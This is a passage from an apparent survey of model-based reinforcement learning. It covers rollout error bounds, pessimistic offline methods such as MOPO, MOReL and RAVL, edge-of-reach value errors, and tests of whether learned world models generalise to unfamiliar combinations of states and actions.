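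Most of the complete failures came from an engineering defect that had gone unnoticed for years because it did not show up in the Gym tasks. The model was mispredicting the results of familiar actions, so the experiments had never tested whether it could generalise to untried ones. Before the follow-up revealed this, it was reasonable to conclude that one-step imagination fails on difficult bodies like the humanoid.

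This also helps explain why MAD-TD succeeds on the same humanoid where MBPO collapses. MAD-TD's model predicts the next compressed state directly, and every number in that state lies between 0 and 1, a range similar to that of the rewards, so it seems to avoid both defects. The small share of imagined data probably helps too, but it can't fully explain the difference, since even a little imagined data harmed the original MBPO. Testing MAD-TD with MBPO's model would show how much each difference matters, but nobody appears to have done this.

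The repaired MBPO's lead over SAC is weaker evidence of generalisation than MAD-TD's simulator test, because the MBPO and SAC agents each collected their own data. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (De Freitas, Ziakas and Russo, 2026) avoided this problem by training policies for a simulated robot arm on a fixed dataset. The method adjusts the policy's proposed actions towards ones the critic values more highly, then uses a world model to look two steps ahead and pick the best of 32 candidates. It then trains the policy to imitate that choice.

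On a task with a single cube, the policy succeeded in 90.9% of trials with the model and 89.3% when the critic chose among the adjusted actions without it. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.1 to 5.6 percentage points, so the model did not clearly improve the success rate. When every imagined transition started from a stored state, the success rate was similar, at 91.2%.

In these runs, the critic learned only from real data, so they did not test training it on imagined transitions, which had helped MAD-TD. When de Freitas and colleagues also trained the critic on imagined transitions, success fell to 30.7%, with very large differences between the three seeds. That variant changed the rewards, the next states and the conditions for updating the policy at once, so the drop could come from wrong predictions about untried actions or from an ordinary defect like the one in MBPO's reward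 scale.

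## What goes wrong when rollouts leave the region covered by the data?

Longer rollouts can reach more distant unvisited states, but they take the model further from its training data. Errors can then build up, and the policy can learn to exploit them. The agent may also rely on value estimates for states that no update has corrected.

### Compounding error and model exploitation

When one prediction is slightly wrong, the next starts from the wrong state. If a model has a 2% chance of predicting the wrong next state at each step, only about 36% of its 50-step rollouts will be free of mistakes. Janner and colleagues prove more generally that if the model's expected error is at most δ at every step, the distribution of states it predicts after t steps differs from the real one by at most tδ. In practice, the error per step tends to rise during a rollout, because each error can carry the rollout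 further from the training data.

"When to Trust Your Model" took a sequence of actions that had produced 450 steps of regular hopping in the Hopper environment and ran it through the learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further and further apart, and the regular motion faded. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate but gave worse policies than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

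Model exploitation is a separate problem. Policy training searches for high predicted returns, so it favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the model estimates their values with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will seem to be worth about 2.5, even though the model is right on average. A long search in a fixed model can find rarer and larger errors, especially where data are scarce.

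Policies don't always exploit the model's errors. Janner and colleagues found that a trained policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its real returns on Hopper, and that the model tended to underestimate real returns across their environments. They suggest that short rollouts give a policy little opportunity to exploit model errors. Their agent also kept collecting data, so a policy that pursued a reward the model wrongly predicted would soon have produced real transitions that contradicted the prediction.

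### When a longer rollout is worth its errors

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound that shows when rollouts are worth using at all. It covers rollouts that branch off from real experience, as MBPO's do:

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′/(1 − γ) ]

The terms are:

- η[π] is the real return of the current policy π.
- η_branch[π] is the return from following the old, data-collecting policy in the real environment up to some point, then the current policy in the model for k steps.
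- r_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor.
- ε_π is the largest difference, over all states, between the action probabilities of the old and current policies.
- ε_m′ is the model's expected error on the states that the current policy visits.

Both errors are total variation distances, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The first two terms in the bracket come from starting rollouts in states that the old policy reached. They add up to γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)², which shrinks as rollouts get longer. The last term comes from using the model's predictions and grows with k.

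Lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps therefore changes the bracket by (ε_m′ − γᵏε_π)/(1 − γ). The first step improves the guarantee only if ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. With a largest reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and a policy change of 0.01, the real return can fall short of the branched return by at most:

| Rollout length (k) | Model error 0.005 | Model error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
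| 1 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 1.66 | 3.76 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 8.24 |

With the smaller error, seven steps give the best guarantee. With the larger one, the best choice is not to use the model.

The training data can only be used to measure the model's error on the old policy's states, ε_m. If nothing is known about how the model generalises, the proof has to use the worst case, an error of ε_m + 2ε_π under the new policy. This is always more than ε_π, so the best rollout length in the worst case is always zero, and the theory doesn't justify using a model.

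To get a more realistic figure, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, went on improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error on each new policy. They approximated the result with a straight line:

ε_m′ ≈ ε_m + gε_π

Here g is the rate at which model error grows as the policy changes. Substituting this into the condition for the first step gives ε_m < (1 − g)ε_π, which can't hold unless g is below 1. The case for imagined rollouts therefore depends on g, which measures generalisation. In their experiments, g fell as the models received more data, so the models had become better at predicting for nearby policies as well as for the policy that collected the data.

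This supports generalisation only over a short distance, since the measurements covered policies that had developed from the original one. They also measured policy change differently from the theorem, so the measured slope can't be inserted directly into the bound. The bound is only a guarantee, so rollouts longer than it supports may still work well.

Short rollouts are the simplest remedy for both compounding error and exploitation. But a rollout of k steps can't reach a state more than k steps from the data, however accurate the model is. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* replaces this fixed limit with an uncertainty threshold, so rollouts can go further where the model is less uncertain.

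### Values of states that do not exist

A single bad prediction can cause lasting errors in value estimates if it leads to a state that can't occur. The agent will never visit that state, so the state's estimated value depends on how the value function was initialised and how it generalises. Bootstrapping then passes this arbitrary value back to real states. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) calls such values hallucinated, and uses the same term for the values of real states that the agent visits too rarely to correct them.

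In the grid world Borderworld, a border of unreachable cells surrounds the area where the agents can move. The only reward is at a goal in the centre. The agents had a model that was perfect except that it let them step into the border, and every value was initialised to 1 to make the border look attractive.

Three of the five tested versions of Dyna could update the values of real states towards those of imagined ones, and all three soon stopped improving. High values had spread from the border into the real cells beside it, so an agent that came near the border kept trying to enter it instead of heading for the goal. The other two versions, which ran the model backwards from real states and used only the values of real states as targets, earned much more reward.

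Borderworld shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common, because the researchers planted both the error and the misleading values. They therefore ran the same methods on three standard tasks, with learned models and random initial weights. In Catcher and Puddleworld, all three vulnerable versions did worse than Q-learning without a model, so planning harmed them. In Cartpole, only one did. Hallucinated values are a plausible cause, but they are hard to measure directly in these tasks, and ordinary compounding error could also have contributed.

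Updating the model during play did not reliably help. An agent that overestimates a state's value will eventually collect data that correct the model, but if it underestimates the value, it will avoid the state and never discover the mistake.

The most successful version, Multi-step Predecessor Dyna, builds each imagined path backwards from a real state and adds up the predicted rewards along it. The path can pass through unvisited states, but it always ends in a state the agent has visited. The method can therefore evaluate new routes to visited states, but not routes that end in unvisited ones.

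### Penalties and reliability boundaries

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and can't collect more, so real experience never corrects the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by subtracting a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the largest loss in return that a unit of error could cause. A policy's return in the penalised model is provably never higher than its real return. The proof starts from the fact that model error affects the return only when the predicted next state has a different value from the real one. This difference in value can't exceed the size of the error multiplied by an upper limit on values.

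The penalty is severe if taken literally. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.02 gives a penalty of about 2, twice the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u from the variance that an ensemble of models predicts. This estimate may be smaller than the true error, so the proof no longer strictly applies.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead ends a rollout at the first unknown state-action pair. A detector marks a pair as known only if it can guarantee that the model's error there is below a threshold. Any other pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which gives a large negative reward. Under MOPO's gradual penalty, a policy can still cross a few uncertain states on the way to a reliable region.

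Kidambi and colleagues also calculate what this caution can cost. Even with unlimited data of the same kind and perfect planning, the learned policy's return may fall short of the best possible by up to

(2R_max/(1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ]

where R_max is the largest size of a reward, E denotes an average, and T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters the unknown region. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 if the best policy stays in known territory for 50 steps, but 11.8 if it leaves after five. Returns in this example lie between −10 and 10, so 11.8 is more than half the full range.

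The model may be right about a state that the detector marks as unknown. In the corridor example, a model might correctly predict the reward in the side passage from its lamp, but MOReL would still steer the agent past the passage if the detector couldn't guarantee that prediction. MOPO leaves more room for generalisation because it would let the agent in if the predicted gain outweighed the penalty. Yu and colleagues report that MOPO outperformed MBPO and earlier offline methods on two control tasks that required the agent to go beyond the data.

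This kind of pessimism is still the usual safeguard, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

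*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region and counts all later rewards as zero, which is equivalent to MOReL without the large negative reward. Zero is a cautious value when rewards are positive, but in a maze with a penalty for every step, it would let the agent avoid further penalties in the rollout by leaving the reliable region.

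Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, call the region in which a model's predictions are reliable its knowledge boundary. They extend DreamerV3 with a group of small networks that predict the encoding of the next observation, and treat disagreement among these networks as a sign that a rollout has left the region. Some disagreement is normal late in a rollout, so the method keeps a running average of disagreement for each step. It flags states where disagreement is well above the average for that step, and discards the whole rollout if it flags too many.

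Because the threshold is relative, it catches rollouts that are unusually uncertain. If nearly every rollout becomes unreliable after ten steps, high disagreement will be normal at that point and the method will keep most of the rollouts.

The agent also receives a bonus reward for this disagreement, which leads it to uncertain places where new data can extend the boundary. After 100,000 training steps in the CARLA driving simulator, it covered an average of 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, but its crashes were more severe (3,064 against 2,449 on the simulator's measure of intensity). These figures combine the effects of the filter and the bonus. As with Dyna-Q+, any gains from the bonus come from real visits rather than generalisation.

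### States at the edge of reach

Values can go badly wrong even when every imagined state is real and every prediction is correct. Suppose an environment has states 0, 1 and 2 in a row, no rewards anywhere, and a single action that moves the agent forward. The model is perfect, every rollout starts in state 0 and lasts two steps, and the discount is 0.9. Each rollout gives the agent two transitions to learn from, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. State 2 supplies a target for state 1, but no transition starts there, so its own value is never updated. If that value happens to start at 10, the error spreads:

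| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After one pass through the transitions | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After two passes | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More rollouts won't help, because they all stop in the same place. If state 0 also had an action that ended the episode with a reward of 5, the agent would reject it for the imaginary 8.1.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout, step k, but no policy can reach it earlier. For random environments, they relax this to allow a very small chance of reaching it earlier. They prove that an error of ε in the value of such a state adds an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the value at step t. The proof works backwards from step k, with each update passing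 on the next state's error multiplied by γ, so the error shrinks at every step but doesn't disappear. In the example, the error is 0.9 × 10 = 9 one step before the end and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 two steps before.

The values in the table stop changing after two passes, but with neural networks values can keep growing, as the weight did in van Hasselt and colleagues' two-state example. Policy training makes this worse by favouring actions that lead to the states whose values are most overestimated.

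The usual account of offline model-based learning blames its failures on the model's errors, which implies that a better model should improve the results. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. They used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and kept the rollouts short. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods all become zero and the methods become identical. The table gives the results on the medium-quality datasets for MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, and for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose:

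| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues gave MOBILE the true dynamics and tested it on nine datasets. Its score fell by more than 80% on five, by 31% on a sixth and by 22% on a seventh, and barely changed on the other two, both for HalfCheetah. They attribute the drops to cutting the rollouts short, because an agent that learns in the real environment also has the true dynamics but can follow an episode to its end.

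The predicted rewards are further evidence that model error was not the main cause. Without a penalty, value estimates with the learned model rose above 10¹⁰, but the rewards the model predicted averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the real ones. With a discount of 0.99, even a reward of 5 at every step would add up to only 500, so the values must have grown through bootstrapping.

Sims and colleagues used a simpler experiment to identify the states responsible. An agent moved around a plane under the true dynamics, in 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. It improved at first, then began to head for states it had never tried acting in, and finally ignored the reward and aimed at an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, which meant correcting values at only 0.4% of the states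 it sampled.

Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) does not need these correct values. It trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. An extra training term keeps the functions diverse. Their estimates tend to differ at states where no update has trained them, so the lowest estimate is conservative there. In the plane experiment, the estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states, and RAVL behaved almost exactly like the agent with the correct values.

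Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states lie. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on the three datasets they checked. The models for these robots are also unusually accurate. On a benchmark where the agent learned from images, RAVL did better with a penalty for model uncertainty, so model error and edge-of-reach states may need separate remedies.

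RAVL lets imagined rollouts go further from the data than a rule that keeps the policy close to it, because it doesn't penalise an unfamiliar state or action if rollouts can reach it early enough to simulate what follows. But it still estimates the value of the last state in a k-step rollout conservatively. Training can therefore establish values up to k − 1 steps from the data. Beyond that, the agent depends on the value function's generalisation, just as an agent without a model does.

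### Offline and online agents in 31 environments

Agents trained on a fixed dataset often end up in unfamiliar states when they act. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied this with DreamerV3 on 31 robotics and game tasks. An Active agent collected its own data over a million steps. A Passive agent trained on the Active agent's complete replay buffer without acting in the environment. A Tandem agent also trained offline, but on the same batches as the Active agent in the same order, and differed from it only in its initial weights.

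On average, both offline agents did worse than the Active one. In a maze task, only the Active agent reached the goal. The states on its final route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. Chen and colleagues explain that small differences in the policy took the offline agents into places that the Active agent had seldom visited. Their models were less accurate there, so they chose poor actions, which took them to even less familiar states. The Active agent could break this cycle because it collected data in the states its own policy reached.

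To test whether the models alone caused the gap, the researchers gave some Tandem agents the same model as the Active agent at every training step. The gap nearly closed in one Hopper task but remained large in a task with a four-legged robot. A model can therefore be good enough for the policy whose data trained it but not for a slightly different one. In Janner and colleagues' bound, g measures this weakness.

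Passive agents did even worse when they trained only on the second half of the Active agent's buffer, because the agent was more expert by then and experts visit a narrow range of states. Data from an agent trained only to explore covered more of the environment, and Passive agents that learned from it generally did better than the explorer. On hard tasks, however, exploration alone produced too little relevant data, and a mixture of exploration and task rewards worked better.

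Some added interaction with the environment also restored performance, so this recovery, too, came from real visits. When Passive agents collected new data with their own policies at regular intervals, an extra 10% was enough to match the Active agents. An adaptive version did about as well with 5.67% on average. It collected data only when the model's error on the agent's current path was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. Its total interaction is somewhat higher than 5.67%, because it also has to run test episodes in the environment to decide when it needs more data.

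## Do learned world models predict unfamiliar combinations correctly?

An agent that departs from the policy that collected its data needs to predict the effects of familiar actions in states where that policy rarely took them. The agent's success is not a reliable measure of how accurate these predictions are, because a planner can reach its goal with a poor model if many action sequences lead there, or fail with a good model that is wrong about the one detail the task depends on.

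### Predicting the policy instead of the action

A model can fit one policy's data without learning what actions do. Nam and colleagues express the transitions that such data contain as

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the data-collecting policy takes that action. The left side does not depend on a because the integral averages over actions. A model that learns T^π instead of T predicts what usually happened next in the data, whatever action the agent proposes.

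Suppose an agent moves along a line with a block at 0, and the expert that supplies the data always steps towards the block. From −5 it takes the action +1 and arrives at −4, and from 5 it takes −1 and arrives at 4. Two rules would fit any amount of data from this expert perfectly. One adds the action to the position, and the other moves the agent one step nearer the block. For the action −1 at −5, which the expert never takes, the first rule correctly predicts −6 and the second predicts −4.

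The marginal support of a factor is the set of values it takes anywhere in the training data, here −5 and 5 for the position and −1 and +1 for the action. The joint support is the set of combinations that occur in the data, here only (−5, +1) and (5, −1). The other two combinations, (−5, −1) and (5, +1), are unfamiliar and make up the combinatorial gap.

Nam and colleagues looked for signs of the second rule in LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed representations of images. For each training state, they replaced the recorded action with each of nine familiar alternatives and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less where the goal left the experts little choice of action. Low sensitivity to actions isn't always a mistake, since an agent pressed against a wall stays put under several actions. But *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence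 Maximization* (2026) describes a similar tendency in robot video models, which can predict expert-like outcomes regardless of the commanded action.

One remedy is to give rare actions more weight in training. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes weighting each action by its probability under a uniform policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If an expert turns right nine times out of ten and left otherwise, each left turn counts 5 times and each right turn about 0.56 times. This can't help with an action the expert never took, because there is no example to reweight. Running more rollouts per candidate action doesn't fix the problem either, because it reduces the variance of the planner's estimate but not its bias.

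### The AnyGoal tasks

AnyGoal tests models in the combinatorial gap by changing the goals of four existing tasks in eight ways:

- In TwoRoom, the agent moves through a gap between two rooms. TR-Route asks it to follow a bent path instead.
- Push-T, the block-pushing task, has three variants. In Avoid-T the agent must reach a corner without touching the T-shaped block, in Stack-T it must lay the block across the target the other way round, and in Anti-goal it must push the block away from the target.
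- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg the arm moves around the box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out and carries it elsewhere.
- In Cube, a robot picks up and moves a cube. In Cube-Hop it moves its gripper between points and leaves the cube alone, and in Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

To make sure that the individual factors were familiar, Nam and colleagues compared each one, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, with the training data in three ways. The range check requires at least 99% of a variant's values to lie between the smallest and largest training values. The second check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a value x lies from the training mean μ relative to the spread of the data:

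d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training values. At least 95% of the variant's values must lie within the distance that covers 99% of the training values. The third check applies the density threshold described earlier to each factor separately, and at least 95% of the variant's values must reach it. This check can detect values that are within the overall range but fall in a gap in the data.

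Every factor passed, although the range check doesn't apply to angles that wrap around. But a variant can pass and still include something unfamiliar. In Cube-Diagonal, each position and angle is familiar, but the training data lack the kind of contact involved, so a failure there is weaker evidence against a model.

### Prediction and planning on the new goals

Five of the models worked from images. LeWorldModel, the Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict compressed representations, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three other predictors received the true physical state. All eight learned only from the base tasks.

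Each model then served a planner that searched for a 25-step action sequence. The planner tried 300 sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted outcomes came closest to the goal, sampled new ones around those, and did this for 30 rounds. This is decision-time planning, so the results say nothing directly about policies trained on imagined rollouts. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the image models and for a transformer network that received the true state:

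| Task | Type | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Base | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| TR-Route | Free movement | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Push-T | Base | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | Free movement | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | Contact | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 |
| Anti-goal | Contact | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 |
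| Insert-Peg | Base | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg | Free movement | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | Contact | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| Cube | Base | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | Free movement | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Contact | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 |

IRASim reached only 5% on Push-T itself, so its failures on the variants of that task reveal little about unfamiliar combinations.

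The most striking failure is on Avoid-T, which requires only movement, yet three of the four image models in the table did far worse on it than on Push-T. The fourth, the Sensorimotor World Model, maintained its performance on Avoid-T and the other free-movement variants. It has the same kind of encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel but also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, so its representation has to preserve what actions change. The two models also differ in how many past frames they receive and how they regularise their representations, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Still, it suggests that a model can avoid the worst failures in free movement even when its data come from goal-directed behaviour. On the contact variants, the Sensorimotor World Model did worse than on Push-T, as did nearly all the other models.

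Prediction error was often a poor guide to planning success. On TR-Route, DriftWorld's error fell to about 1% of its level on the base task, but its success rate dropped from 90% to 73%. On Cube-Hop, the Sensorimotor World Model's error over five environment steps rose 84-fold, but its success rate rose slightly, from 73% to 75%. Nam and colleagues point out that free movement usually offers many routes to a goal, so a planner can tolerate errors that would make a task requiring precise contact fail.

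### Predictors that receive the true state

Objects in familiar positions can combine into an image that was not in the model's training data. A model that works from images may then fail because it represents the scene incorrectly, even if it has learned how objects move. The three predictors given the true state did not have this problem, and each did at least as well on the free-movement variants as on the base tasks. On Avoid-T, the true-state transformer always succeeded, so the image models probably failed there because of how they represent the scene.

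On every contact variant, however, all three true-state predictors did worse than on the corresponding base task, so poor vision can't be the only cause of failure. On Extract-Peg, their success rates fell from 71–74% to 17–25%.

Over five steps, the transformer's prediction error also rose to 476 times its base-task level on Stack-T and 940 times on Cube-Diagonal, compared with 1.2 times on Avoid-T. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because the transformer's error on the base tasks was tiny. Another true-state predictor had an error about 900 times as large on the base Cube task, and its error fell on Cube-Diagonal. The three predictors' errors on Cube-Diagonal were fairly close, between about 0.03 and 0.05.

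AnyGoal also does not show how much of each drop comes from novelty, because Nam and colleagues did not train any model on the variants. Extracting a peg may simply be harder to predict and plan than inserting one. On Cube, the Sensorimotor World Model succeeded more than twice as often as any true-state predictor, so planning with the true state does not set an upper limit on success. The model's representation may have given the planner a more useful measure of distance to the goal.

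### Gaps in the data and failures of vision

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that such failures come mainly from gaps in the data rather than from a model's design. Hansen and Wang trained a video model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, then shuffled the actions between examples to test whether the model used them. They counted the model as ignoring the actions if its error with shuffled actions was less than 1.1 times its ordinary error.

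Sampling tasks equally, rather than frames, during further training raised this ratio by 0.29 on average. When only the image encoder trained on the rebalanced data, while the dynamics model continued with the old sampling, the ratio rose by 0.02. The data mixture therefore affected how much the model relied on its actions.

Other results fit the coverage explanation less well. Hansen and Wang scored several warning signs by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Three measures of the model's instability scored between 0.87 and 0.89 for ignored actions and between 0.92 and 0.94 for rollouts that diverged from the real scene. Nearest-neighbour distance, a more direct measure of novelty, scored only 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for divergence. The amount of motion in the scene, used alone, scored 0.93 for divergence. These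 figures don't show that missing data explain every failure, though distance may be a crude measure of coverage.

Hansen and Wang also held out ten whole tasks, which was a harder test than AnyGoal because the scenes were new. The encoder failed first on these tasks. In an unfamiliar maze, it might put the agent and the goal in the right places but reconstruct the walls of a maze from its training data. A rollout from that reconstruction has the wrong walls, however well the model has learned how walls work.

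Training only the dynamics model on fifty episodes of random actions from each new task hardly helped. On a standard measure of image quality, its predicted frames were still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last real frame. When the encoder was also trained on these episodes, the predictions became 2.7 decibels better than repeating the frame, but this improvement isn't generalisation because it depended on real experience of the new tasks.

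Before this extra training, planning in the new tasks scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. This looks like some transfer despite very poor images. However, the planner started its search from the suggestions of a policy that imitated the training data, and this policy may account for part of the score.

### Drones and obstacle layouts

In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) tested each of their world models in the settings that the others had trained on, a comparison that AnyGoal lacks. They trained four DreamerV3 models for a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that had to fly past five obstacles using depth images. The models differed in how the obstacles varied during training. For each model, a policy then trained on imagined rollouts while the agent collected a million real steps in the same kind of layout.

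The table shows how the models and policies did when every test flight had a new, fully random layout, and how the policies did with ten obstacles instead of five:

| Layouts in training | Model's prediction error, random layouts | Policy's success, random layouts | Policy's success, ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 3.07 | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 3.56 | 90.0% | 55.5% |
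| Evenly spread positions | 2.50 | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| Fully random positions | 1.47 | 88.0% | 67.0% |

The last two models trained on continuously changing layouts, so nearly every test layout was a new combination of familiar obstacle positions. Their policies handled these layouts well, which is good evidence that training on varied combinations prepares an agent for new ones.

The model trained on five layouts made the worst predictions for random layouts, but its policy did about as well in those layouts as the best of the other policies. The policy received a real depth image at every step, so it could react to obstacles its model would have predicted badly. The models also kept learning after the researchers measured these errors, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

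In a real L-shaped corridor with industrial objects as obstacles, the policy trained on the single fixed layout failed all three trials, while the other three policies succeeded every time. Zanatta and colleagues also trained PPO, an algorithm without a world model, but tested it only on the kind of layout it had trained on. Their results therefore show that varied training data helped, but not whether training with imagined rollouts made the policies more robust than training without them.

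### Favourable case studies

Some recent video models seem able to combine familiar elements in new ways. *H3-World* (2026) trained a model of game video on 83 of the 135 possible combinations of character and camera commands. When given a new pair of commands, each of which it had seen in other combinations, the model followed both, even from starting images unlike its training data. *UniAction* (2026) presents three long videos that combine forces, camera movements, hand poses and robot poses, although each training example contained only one of these. These results are encouraging, but one pair and three videos are too few to show how often such combinations fail.

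*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) varied one condition at a time. In one case study, the model simulated an egg falling from three heights onto ten surfaces. The egg broke on hard surfaces, bounced on soft ones such as pillows, and survived only the lower drops onto cardboard or water. On a single layer of bubble wrap, the egg wrongly bounced as if the surface were much softer. In another study, a surfer missed a wave when standing up 3 seconds into it, caught the same wave when standing up at 5 seconds, and wiped out at 9 seconds. A search of the training captions found breaking eggs and surfers, but not this range of surfaces or timings.

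These outcomes don't show that the video model had learned the physics, because PAN 2 first uses a large language model to describe what will happen and then a video model to generate the scene. The language model's description set the broad outcome in most of the egg cases, and that model may well have learned about falling eggs from text. The combinations may therefore have been new only to the video model.

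The researchers also judged these examples by whether the results changed in the expected direction, rather than by comparing them with recorded outcomes. A separate, more demanding test checked each step of everyday chores individually. PAN 2 completed 75.1% of the steps, but finished the whole chore in only 34.0% of simulations. Without the language model, it finished none.

### Evidence of memorisation

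A model might also predict familiar data well because it has memorised trajectories, which would help little with a new combination. *Imagined Memorisation* (Ng, 2026) tested DreamerV3 and IRIS on four Atari games using membership inference, methods for guessing from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given example.

A test based on reconstruction quality distinguished training trajectories from others almost perfectly for IRIS in Ms. Pac-Man (AUC 0.999). It caught 98% of the training trajectories and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A similar test was much weaker for DreamerV3 in Krull (AUC 0.68). A more standard test, based on the model's training loss, flagged none of the training trajectories for the same IRIS model. Across all the games, this loss-based test scored below chance in five of eight evaluations.

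Ng attributes the disagreement to a mismatch between the states in the two sets of trajectories, which came from different policies, and concludes that memorisation is concentrated in the decoder, the part of the model that produces images. But the mismatch could also explain the high AUC if the model predicts familiar kinds of states better than unfamiliar ones, even if it hasn't memorised any trajectory.

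A model can memorise particular images and also learn rules that apply elsewhere, so even clear memorisation would not rule out generalisation. The audit did not test either model's predictions for unfamiliar combinations, so it can't show whether those predictions would be correct.

### Why some combinations are easier than others

Nam and colleagues describe one condition under which a model should handle new combinations. Suppose that in each regime, such as free movement or contact, the next value of factor k depends only on a small set of inputs, u_k. The whole state may be new, but if every u_k lies within its own training support and the model has learned each rule there with an error of at most ε_k, then the total error is at most

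√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

With three factors and errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, for example, the limit is 0.03, however unfamiliar the combination as a whole.

Differences in how much the combined factors interact would explain much of the disagreement. When an agent moves freely, its next position doesn't depend on where the block is, so an unfamiliar pairing of agent and block positions need not make prediction harder. During a push, the result depends on both positions, the block's angle and the direction of movement, and expert data may cover few of those combinations. Character and camera commands in a game probably interact much less, which makes the pair tested in *H3-World* an easier case.

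The condition isn't enough for the agent on the line, because the rule for movement takes position and action together as its input, and that pair is missing from the expert's data. A model can predict the move correctly only if it has learned that an action shifts the agent by the same amount everywhere. Its architecture or more varied data might encourage this, but a model can fit the expert's data without learning it.

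The model also has to recognise which rule applies. In a long rollout, a small accumulated error in the predicted position of a gripper can determine whether the gripper touches the cube. The model may then apply the rule for free movement instead of the one for contact, even if it has learned both correctly.

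## Do agents that imagine do better on tasks they were not trained on?

A model that predicts unfamiliar situations correctly is useful only if the agent also acts well in them. Several groups have therefore trained agents on one set of levels, puzzles or scenes and tested them on another. Refinement alone can't explain success on these tests, but agents without a model can generalise too, so how to interpret a high score depends on which agent it is compared with.

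### Search in new mazes

Before every move, MuZero uses its model to search a tree of imagined futures, adding one predicted state per simulation. It favours the actions that the search explored most. It also improves its policy by training it to imitate the search results.

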